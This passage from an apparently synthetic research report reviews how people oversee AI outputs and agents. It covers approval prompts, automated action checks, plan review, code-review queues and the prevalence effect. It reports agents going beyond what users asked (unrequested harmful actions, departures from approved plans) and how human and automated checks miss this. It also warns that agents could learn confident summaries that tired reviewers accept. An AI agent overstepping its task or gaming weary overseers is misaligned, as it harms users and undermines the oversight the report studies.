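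The forcing designs bothered people less than the paper's summary suggests. People rated them as more complex, but not as significantly more difficult or less likeable. The benefits were uneven on the full task, which required identifying the ingredient and choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved at identifying the ingredient.

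Later results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. It also cites a study in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did, so withholding part of the AI's work is not always an improvement. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing steps made people follow automation more, and notes that physicians grow tired of repeated alerts.

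### Combining the two

The two views are more compatible than they first appear, because Vasconcelos and colleagues treat a forcing step as another way to change the effort involved. A reviewer who has already worked out an answer has done most of the check, so accepting the AI's answer unread saves little. The forcing step therefore reduces the effort a reviewer can save by not checking, whereas evidence that is easy to check reduces the effort of checking itself.

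Neither works if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the case. In the meal experiment, unaided people identified the right ingredient for almost half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so they had useful knowledge to contribute. A thirty-second wait would not help someone who cannot assess a patient's risk of violence. A designer can first check whether reviewers have the necessary knowledge by measuring their unaided accuracy on cases the AI is known to get wrong.

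When the software shows quotations without a verdict, it does the searching, but the reviewer still has to reach a conclusion. Jain and colleagues compare this to cognitive forcing. This design avoids the extra step of asking for the reviewer's judgement and then showing the AI's, though reviewers still need time to read and decide.

Showing the AI's verdict after the reviewer has answered might catch some mistakes, but it could also lead the reviewer to abandon a correct answer. In the second-round DeepMind data, a single reviewer with quotations would disagree with the AI on about 106 of the 280 sentences and be right on about 71 of them. A reviewer who always switched to the AI's verdict would therefore fix about 35 mistakes and create about 71. Sending the disagreements to a second person, who sees the quotations but neither verdict, would avoid the pressure to switch but require about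 106 more ratings.

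## Asking people to approve an AI agent's actions

An AI *agent* can do harm before anyone reads its output, whereas a wrong answer does harm only once someone relies on it. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. It chooses each step based on the results so far. The reviewer judges a proposed action, and the finished work may not show what the agent did along the way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the resulting code.

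A designer can ask a person for a decision at four points.

| When the person decides | What the person judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | One command, edit or message | Many prompts with little context |
| Once, for a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Only for exceptions | Actions that a rule or an automated check picks out | Nobody reviews the other actions |
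| After the work | The result and a record of the steps | Some harm cannot be undone |

Many products combine several of these. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, the 17 developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards, but rarely watched it work.

### A prompt before every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

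A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would have approved 97% of all the commands. People may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. To measure whether people notice dangerous commands, researchers have to plant some.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also put the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a second AI model decides whether to block an action. The counts below are calculated from the published figures.

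| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%. The check stopped 937 commands on its own, and adding the people's decisions would have raised the total by only six, to 943. If people had also stopped 13.6% of the commands that the check missed, they would have added about 16. Some kinds of dangerous command therefore seem to have been hard for both to catch.

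People also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Other monitoring work shows the same pattern of decline in people.

The testers were working on a staged project, so a bad command would not have damaged their own work. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they did not know which behaviour mattered. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. Still, developers protecting their own work would have to notice more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it leaves out false alarms.

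Data from real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, an AI model graded the harm.

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of a set of less obvious dangers, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code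 change may not want it to overwrite the change's history.

Users can immediately answer a question about what they meant. When requests are vague, a person might therefore add more than six catches in a thousand if they are asked about the intention instead of being shown a line of code.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that agents usually show the raw command on a single line, while plans and before-and-after comparisons of files give the reviewer much more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but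 approving it permits whatever the file contains.

Many developers appear to know that they don't read permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

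Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, 105 of whom carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of these 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so warnings alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

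### Asking only about exceptions

Auto mode is a form of routing. File reads and searches run immediately, and so do edits inside the project, because developers can review and reverse them. Most other actions go to the automated check. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence it. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person resumes approving actions.

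Users can also write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both approaches against prompting the user for every action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

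| | Prompt for every action | AI check picks exceptions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds per person, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about such actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people didn't decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules and prompting for every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between the rules and the AI check did not. Yan also added some participants to the rules group later, without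 random assignment.

The middle column shows that many errors can remain even when routing works perfectly. The AI check sent all seven excessive actions to the participants, who then approved almost half of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter, and it saved only about 22 seconds, presumably because the removed prompts were the easiest to answer.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. When Yan's assistant offered to phone the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people prompted for every action agreed, and many may have wanted the call. The experiment measured whether people kept the agent within its task, which is a stricter test than whether they prevented harm.

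### Reviewing a plan

A plan gives the reviewer more context than a single command and requires one decision instead of dozens. The reviewer can also correct it before the agent does work it would have to redo. But reviewers can skim a plan too. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later.

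The Waypoint system tries to direct the reviewer's limited attention. It presents the agent's assumptions separately, with the evidence for each, and marks decisions that depart from the request or the existing code. It collapses details that only the agent needs. Each phase ends with tests that the work must pass. Reviewers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a test, and the agent then revises the plan.

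Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The plans were for two new features in a bookmark manager the developers had never worked on.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions by reviewers | 54 | 83 |
| About tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| About what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
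| About how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Average minutes of review and revision | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| Reviewers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Reviewers made more interventions with Waypoint, but they also took more than twice as long. They made one intervention every 3.5 minutes with Waypoint and one every 2.4 minutes without it. For interventions about tests, evidence or behaviour, which matter most, the rate was one every eight minutes with Waypoint and one every ten without it. Waypoint therefore seems to have helped mostly by leading reviewers to spend more time and focus on more important questions. The times include the agent's revisions, so these rates understate how fast people worked.

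Neither ratings on the NASA-TLX workload scales nor scores on a short quiz about the code and the plan differed significantly, but people were significantly more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes. The extra confidence may be justified, since the agents carried out more of what reviewers had asked for. But Felder and colleagues did not plant any faults in the plans, so the experiment cannot show whether Waypoint raises the catch rate. Every finished program, including 16 that agents wrote without a plan, passed all the tests of the required behaviour, so the tasks left little room for better plans to improve the result.

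The tests also missed some failures. One program written from an ordinary plan passed them all but lacked the web and mobile changes that the plan called for. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they were given and did worse with a poor plan than with none. Approving a plan is therefore useful only if someone later compares the work with it.

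How often people accept plans also varies. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, another system that requires approval before coding, where engineers accepted 82% of plans, compared with 61% in Claude Code. They also cite *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) as evidence that a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. In that study, people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks and then followed its execution. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes in their plans, so a faulty plan may now look even more convincing.

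*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, in a study with 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms of supervision, but these forms did much less to help people correct the ones that still occurred. Planning seems to prevent problems better than it prepares people to notice them.

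### Checks during and after the work

An agent that asks for approval only at the end can waste a lot of work. If it makes a mistake at step 4 of 20, the user has to find the mistake at the end and have the agent redo 17 steps. Confirming every step avoids this but takes 20 checks. With a check after every fifth step, the user can find the mistake after step 5, and the agent redoes two steps.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) modelled this trade-off to place checks where they should minimise the user's total time. In a test with 48 people, checks at these points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model minimises time, so a designer concerned about rare, serious harm would need to add a measure of that harm.

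People who watch an agent continuously can miss problems outside the item it selects, just as reviewers can miss problems outside a highlight. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervision helped people avoid manipulative web designs, such as false claims of scarcity, in 14 of 16 tasks. But several participants admitted that they had looked only at the item the agent had selected and overlooked manipulation elsewhere on the page.

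*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review a web-browsing agent's work after it finishes. In the first study, 12 people worked with the agent on three tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts were wrong. One participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the agent had added only two.

The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it reduced the time they needed to find errors by 0.65 standard deviations, but accuracy rose by only 0.18, too little to be meaningful. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer than with the old interface. A study this small gives only rough estimates, but together with the Waypoint results, it suggests that a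 clearer display can raise confidence without improving people's judgement. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

### Automate approval or support the approver

One response to these results is to let software approve routine actions and ask people only about plans, boundaries and serious exceptions. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. Its strongest argument is that without an automated check there would often be no check at all, since a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with all permission prompts switched off. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

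Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that reducing the number of prompts does not solve this underlying problem. An agent produces more than a person can follow, so the person approves quickly and stops practising the skills the work requires. The person then loses track of what the agent is doing and is least prepared to step in when a rare, serious failure occurs. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

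They add that hasty approval could make later agents worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train on it, agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. Those summaries would encourage people to check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build agents around the needs of the person supervising them. An agent could require the person to record their own view before seeing its recommendation, or to explicitly verify a consequential step. It could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to give people breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them regularly work without AI and stop rewarding them for sheer output.

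Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorise a series of actions as it carries them out. They also argue that better explanations will not be enough, since explanations can increase misplaced trust and cannot prevent fatigue. They respond to the claim that better-aligned agents will need less oversight by saying that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make the problem worse.

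Their paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence on lost skills comes from tasks such as essay writing. They also acknowledge that people may dislike designs that make them think harder. The evidence that approval prompts fail is stronger than the evidence that these remedies would work for agents.

The two positions overlap: Mitchell and colleagues also favour letting agents act within set limits so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement. They disagree more about whether automating routine approval is enough. In Anthropic's test, the testers became less attentive as routine prompts accumulated, which suggests that such prompts are a poor way to keep people alert. But Yan's participants were no stricter when they saw fewer prompts, which supports the view that the remaining decisions need a better design. A longer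 study could compare how well developers judge plans after several months with and without automated approval.

### Sorting ten actions

A designer who wants to reserve human review for important decisions has to define which decisions are important. Two useful criteria are whether someone can undo the action and how much harm it would do if it were wrong. In terms of Chow's rule, being easy to undo lowers an action's loss L, so the agent can take it without review with less certainty.

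Suppose an online shop asks an agent to fix a fault that has overcharged 300 customers. The owner has approved a plan to repair the checkout page, refund the customers and write to them. Here is an invented but plausible way to sort ten of the agent's actions.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout code | Nothing to undo | Low | Agent proceeds |
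| Edit a separate copy of the code | Yes | Low | Agent proceeds, and a person sees the changes later |
| Tell the shop's developer that work has begun | No | Low | Agent proceeds |
| Delete a folder of old test files | No | Moderate | Agent moves the folder to a recycle bin instead |
| Install software that the plan did not mention | Partly, since it may already have run | Moderate | Automated check, then a person if the check blocks it |
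| Put the repaired page on the live site | Yes, within minutes | High | Person approves, with the test results |
| Refund the 300 customers | Hardly | High | Person approves the list and the total |
| Email the 300 customers | No | High | Person approves the text in the same request |
| Delete old orders from the live database | Only from a backup | High | Person does it, if it is needed at all |
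| Send customer records to an outside debugging service | No | Very high | Agent never does it |

After approving the plan, the owner would normally have two requests to answer, one about the live site and one about the refunds and emails. Combining the refunds with the emails also lets the owner notice if the two lists of customers differ. Deleting old orders has nothing to do with the overcharging, so a request to delete them would be a sign that the agent had strayed from its task.

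The recycle bin makes deletion reversible, so the agent doesn't have to ask first. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this approach more generally, through drafts, trial runs and staged changes. The last row is a fixed limit, like those in OpenAI's browsing agent Operator. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

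The sorting has to depend on what an action affects, because the same delete command can remove a scratch file or a year of orders. It should also account for totals, because an agent that issues $5 refunds one at a time could spend $1,500 without reaching a per-payment limit. And a change is reversible only if someone notices the problem in time. The owner can restore the old checkout page within minutes, but can't recover the sales lost over a weekend when nobody was checking it.

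No list made in advance will cover every request. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that people oversee changes to the terms of the delegation instead of approving individual actions. If the agent found that the fault had affected 3,000 customers, it would check with the owner before refunding anyone, even though the owner had already approved refunds.

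The request can show why it needs a decision. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make clear whether an action can be reversed. For the refunds, the owner might see the number of customers, the total, a few sample calculations and a note that the shop cannot easily recover the money. The owner would then have to decide only whether these customers should receive these amounts, and could do so without reading the payment system's commands.

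## Sizing, ordering and pacing the work

After software has removed the routine cases, someone still has to decide how large each remaining case should be, which comes first and how many a person judges in one sitting. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from *code review*, in which a colleague reads a developer's proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. Most teams use a *pull request*, a web page that lists the changed files and lets the reviewer comment, ask for corrections or approve.

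*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. Small teams met face to face with written checklists, and Fagan reported that they found up to 80% of errors before testing began. Later research found that people noticed most defects while preparing alone for the meeting, and lighter reviews without meetings replaced the formal inspections.

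### How large a change should be

A change is hard to review when it mixes several purposes. Suppose an AI agent corrects a rounding error in an invoice and also renames a function in 30 files. The correction may be four lines long, but the reviewer has to find it among hundreds of edits that only alter a name. If the agent submits the renaming separately, automated tests can check most of it, and the reviewer can concentrate on the four lines.

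Splitting changes may reduce false alarms more than it helps people find defects. In an experiment that Marco di Biase and colleagues published in 2019, 28 developers reviewed either one mixed change or the same work divided into separate changes. Those who reviewed the divided changes reported fewer false alarms but did not find more real defects.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Files were least likely to need a later bug fix when the request contained about ten files, and more likely when it was very small or very large. Very small requests may do worse because they give reviewers too little context. But more than half of all the files were later involved in a bug fix, so many of those fixes probably had nothing to do with a poor review. The finding is therefore weak evidence for a target of ten files.

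In the same data, each additional file in a request lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file's odds in a request of 15 files are about 40% of what they would be in a request of five.

A checklist can break up the work without splitting the change. In 2022, Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues compared reviews done without guidance, with a checklist, and with a guided checklist that also prescribed how to proceed. The guided checklist helped more on a simple review, and the ordinary checklist helped more on a complex one, but guidance was not strongly linked to performance overall. The checklist showed some potential to lower cognitive load, but people with a higher load performed better, so lowering it would be a poor goal in itself. Most participants had little or no reviewing experience.

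### Which file comes first

Review platforms usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers find. In the study, 106 participants, most of them software developers, were asked to review a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants.

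One defect was in a discount rule. Customers at membership level 2 should have received 10% off, but the code gave the discount only above level 2. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program apply an extra shipping charge to orders from the UK.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
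| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was significant for the discount error (p = 0.011) but not for the missing "break" (p = 0.346). The odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower in the last position. Rahman and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be found, but the figure is a reduction in odds and applies only to the discount error.

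Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters thought that file position had not affected whether they found the discount error, so asking reviewers to watch for the effect may not be enough.

A designer can put the file with the most serious possible consequences first. If two people review the same change, they can start from opposite ends. Software can also suggest an order. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% of developers used AI to prioritise their attention between changes and 13% between pull requests. But a bad ranking would do harm by putting a dangerous file where reviewers look least.

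### When the queue grows

When output grows faster than the time available to review it, reviewers can end up approving more changes without comment. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and the median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of requests that received automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

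After the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from the first human review to acceptance and received about 9% more human comments, but they did not need more rounds of review. By contrast, an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. The extra work per change may therefore depend on the setting, but neither result suggests that AI-written code is quicker to review.

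AI-written code may appear to get less review partly because of who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often in open-source AI projects, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

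Reviewers may also become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents, totaling 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

| | Earliest tenth of each person's reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

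Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The changes did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues favour *habituation* as the explanation, meaning that people inspect less after a run of good experiences. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

That pattern would also appear if the agents had improved, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults approves more and has less to write. All the main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to give new and experienced reviewers the same faulty changes.

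### Fatigue and rare errors

Attention can also fall within a single session. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report occasional double jumps. People missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

The decline in accuracy over time seen in vigilance experiments may not apply directly to reviewing. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in those experiments look for brief signals, whereas someone screening an image can keep looking until they choose to move on. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, accuracy did not fall over the 150 images, but Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after dozens of approval prompts. The decline seems to depend on the task, so a time limit from one kind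 of work is a poor guide to another.

Even people who are not tired miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated this *prevalence effect* in a 2005 visual search experiment. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated *sensitivity*, how well people can tell targets from other things, from the *criterion*, how much evidence people require before reporting a target. When targets were rare, sensitivity did not reliably change, but people required much more evidence. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, though signs of publication bias suggest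 the true figure is smaller.

The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that "nothing here" was correct. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), medical professionals and novices looked for abnormal blood cells. Both groups showed the prevalence effect with feedback and little or no effect without it. With feedback, the effect was weaker among the professionals. But the paper also reviews earlier experiments which found that knowing targets are rare can produce the effect even without feedback.

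Adding reviewers may not solve the problem, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people knew that 10% of the cells were abnormal. Individuals missed 51.1% of the abnormal cells, and a majority vote of seven people missed more, because a majority improves on its members only if each is right more than half the time.

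Their field experiment with 290 people tested two remedies. Abnormal cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images, but the practice images mixed in with them, which came with feedback, were either 20% or 50% abnormal. People who saw the balanced practice images missed fewer abnormal cells but raised more false alarms. The other remedy was to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no and correct it afterwards:

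ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and software fits α and β to the practice images. A positive β raises every estimate. When each person's estimates were corrected, and then the average across nine people was corrected too, misses fell to about 9% and false alarms stayed near 3%, even when only 20% of the practice images were abnormal. Nine judgements per case would be too many for most code reviews, but a team could still ask its reviewers for a probability and check whether their estimates are consistently too low.

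### How filtering changes the mix

Routing should help with the prevalence effect because it concentrates errors:

error rate in the queue = error rate among all cases × share of errors sent to people ÷ share of cases sent to people

In the invented example at the start of the report, 5% of cases were wrong, and software sent reviewers 15% of the cases, which contained 60% of the errors. So 20% of the cases in the reviewers' queue were wrong. But if the AI improves until only 0.1% of all cases are wrong, the same routing produces a queue in which 0.4% are wrong.

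In a simple model, faulty cases look more suspicious than sound ones by two standard deviations on average, and the suspicion scores in each group follow a bell curve. A reviewer who flags every case above the midpoint between the two averages misses 16% of errors. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting both missed errors and false alarms, will demand more evidence before flagging a case when errors are rare.

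| Error rate among all cases | Errors missed without filtering | Error rate in the filtered queue | Errors missed in that queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 20% | 38% |
| 1% | 90% | 4% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.4% | 96% |

The model overstates how many errors reviewers miss. The people in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials, though their task was probably easier. The model also assumes that filtered cases are as easy to judge as the rest, whereas software usually sends people the hard ones. But it shows that a reviewer can miss most errors while making very few mistakes overall, so rewarding overall accuracy encourages the wrong behaviour. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best place for the line at an error rate of 5% is the halfway point again.

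As the AI improves, a designer can keep the error rate in the review queue from falling by sending people fewer cases, which also leaves them time for other work. This works as long as the software can still pick out the same share of errors. If it can't, the designer must choose between a queue with hardly any errors and letting more errors go unreviewed.

Direct tests with AI are scarce, and their results do not fully match the findings from visual search. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues used images that a routing method had passed to people. When one type of galaxy made up 10% of the queue, people classified 79% or 86% of that type correctly, depending on which type was rare. They did worse on the common type, the opposite of the prevalence effect. They received no feedback, which may explain the difference, and neither type was an error they had to look for.

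Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a task closer to real review. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, failed visibly or contained a hidden defect that the available checks did not catch. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that they started checking again because an AI had cited a non-existent article. The interviews did not establish how long such an effect lasts.

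A team could create such reminders deliberately. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including slower responses and working in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also led to more false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next* also found that a block of rare targets with feedback made people more reluctant to report targets in the next block. This supports starting a session with a few known cases, many of them faulty, which is a different technique from mixing seeded errors into the real queue.

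### A morning of code review

Suppose a team's agents submit single-purpose changes of about 60 lines, and 20% of the changes that reach human reviewers are faulty. One reviewer's morning could look like this.

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 9:30–9:40 | Known examples, half of them faulty, with the answer after each |
| 9:40–10:20 | Four changes |
| 10:20–10:30 | Break away from the screen |
| 10:30–11:20 | Five changes |
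| 11:20–11:30 | Break away from the screen |
| 11:30–12:20 | Five changes |

The reviewer judges 14 changes at six per hour of reviewing, or about five per hour including the warm-up and breaks. Some of these figures have much better support than others.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| 60 lines per change | Close to the median of 61 at the company that He and colleagues studied, which is evidence of what is usual, not what is best |
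| Ten minutes per change | Partly evidence: in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the first and last files, of about 45 lines each, were on screen for six to nine minutes. The rest is an assumed allowance for longer changes and written comments |
| Most consequential file first | An experiment, but with a clear effect for only one of two defects |
| Warm-up with frequent errors | Experiments on images; its value for code and its length are assumptions |
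| 50-minute sessions, ten-minute breaks, three sessions | Assumptions |

Ten minutes may be too short. Counting both defects, participants in the file-order experiment found 102 of a possible 212, or 48%. A team that needs a higher catch rate should first test giving reviewers more time per change, using cases with known errors.

The plan also sets a limit on the queue. Four reviewers can judge 56 changes in a morning. If 80 arrive, they would have only seven minutes for each. It is safer for the team to decide which 24 will wait or go through without human review, and to record that decision, than to let the reviewers speed up without saying so.

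At an error rate of 20%, each reviewer sees about three faulty changes a morning. At 2%, each would see about one every three or four mornings, and the team should then consider sending reviewers fewer changes. To test whether 50 minutes is too long, the team can shuffle changes of similar risk and compare how many known errors reviewers notice early and late in a session. Without shuffling, a queue that puts the riskiest changes first would have fewer errors near the end, and the drop in errors found could look like fatigue.

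## Checking that the narrowed review still catches errors

Nearly every choice in a narrowed review, from the confidence threshold to session length, depends on conditions that differ between teams, so each team has to test its own process. It can do this in five steps.

1. Compare the narrowed review with full review on the same cases.
2. Score the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong.
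3. Check a random sample of the cases that software accepted and nobody saw.
4. Plant known errors among the cases that people review.
5. Repeat the tests when the models or the reviewers change.

Most teams already have more easily collected numbers, such as the approval rate, but these don't measure how many errors the review catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 50, and another rejects every twentieth output without reading any of them. Both approve 95%, but the second catches only two or three errors. Agreement with the AI has the same flaw, since approving an output means agreeing with it. A perfect reviewer would agree with this AI 95% of the time, while one who approved everything without reading it would agree 100% of the time.

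Reviewers' satisfaction can be just as misleading, because people may miss more errors with a design they find easy. Irons and colleagues found this with AI explanations.

### Comparing with full review

The team should draw the test cases at random before any software has sorted them, so that they include cases the software would accept. Half the reviewers judge the first half of the cases in full and the second half in narrowed form, and the others do the reverse. Each reviewer therefore uses both methods without judging any case twice.

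Full review also misses errors, so its results can't be treated as the correct answers. Experts should determine the correct answer for each case, with as much time as they need. If they check only the cases where full and narrowed review disagree, they will overlook the errors that both missed, and both catch rates will look too high.

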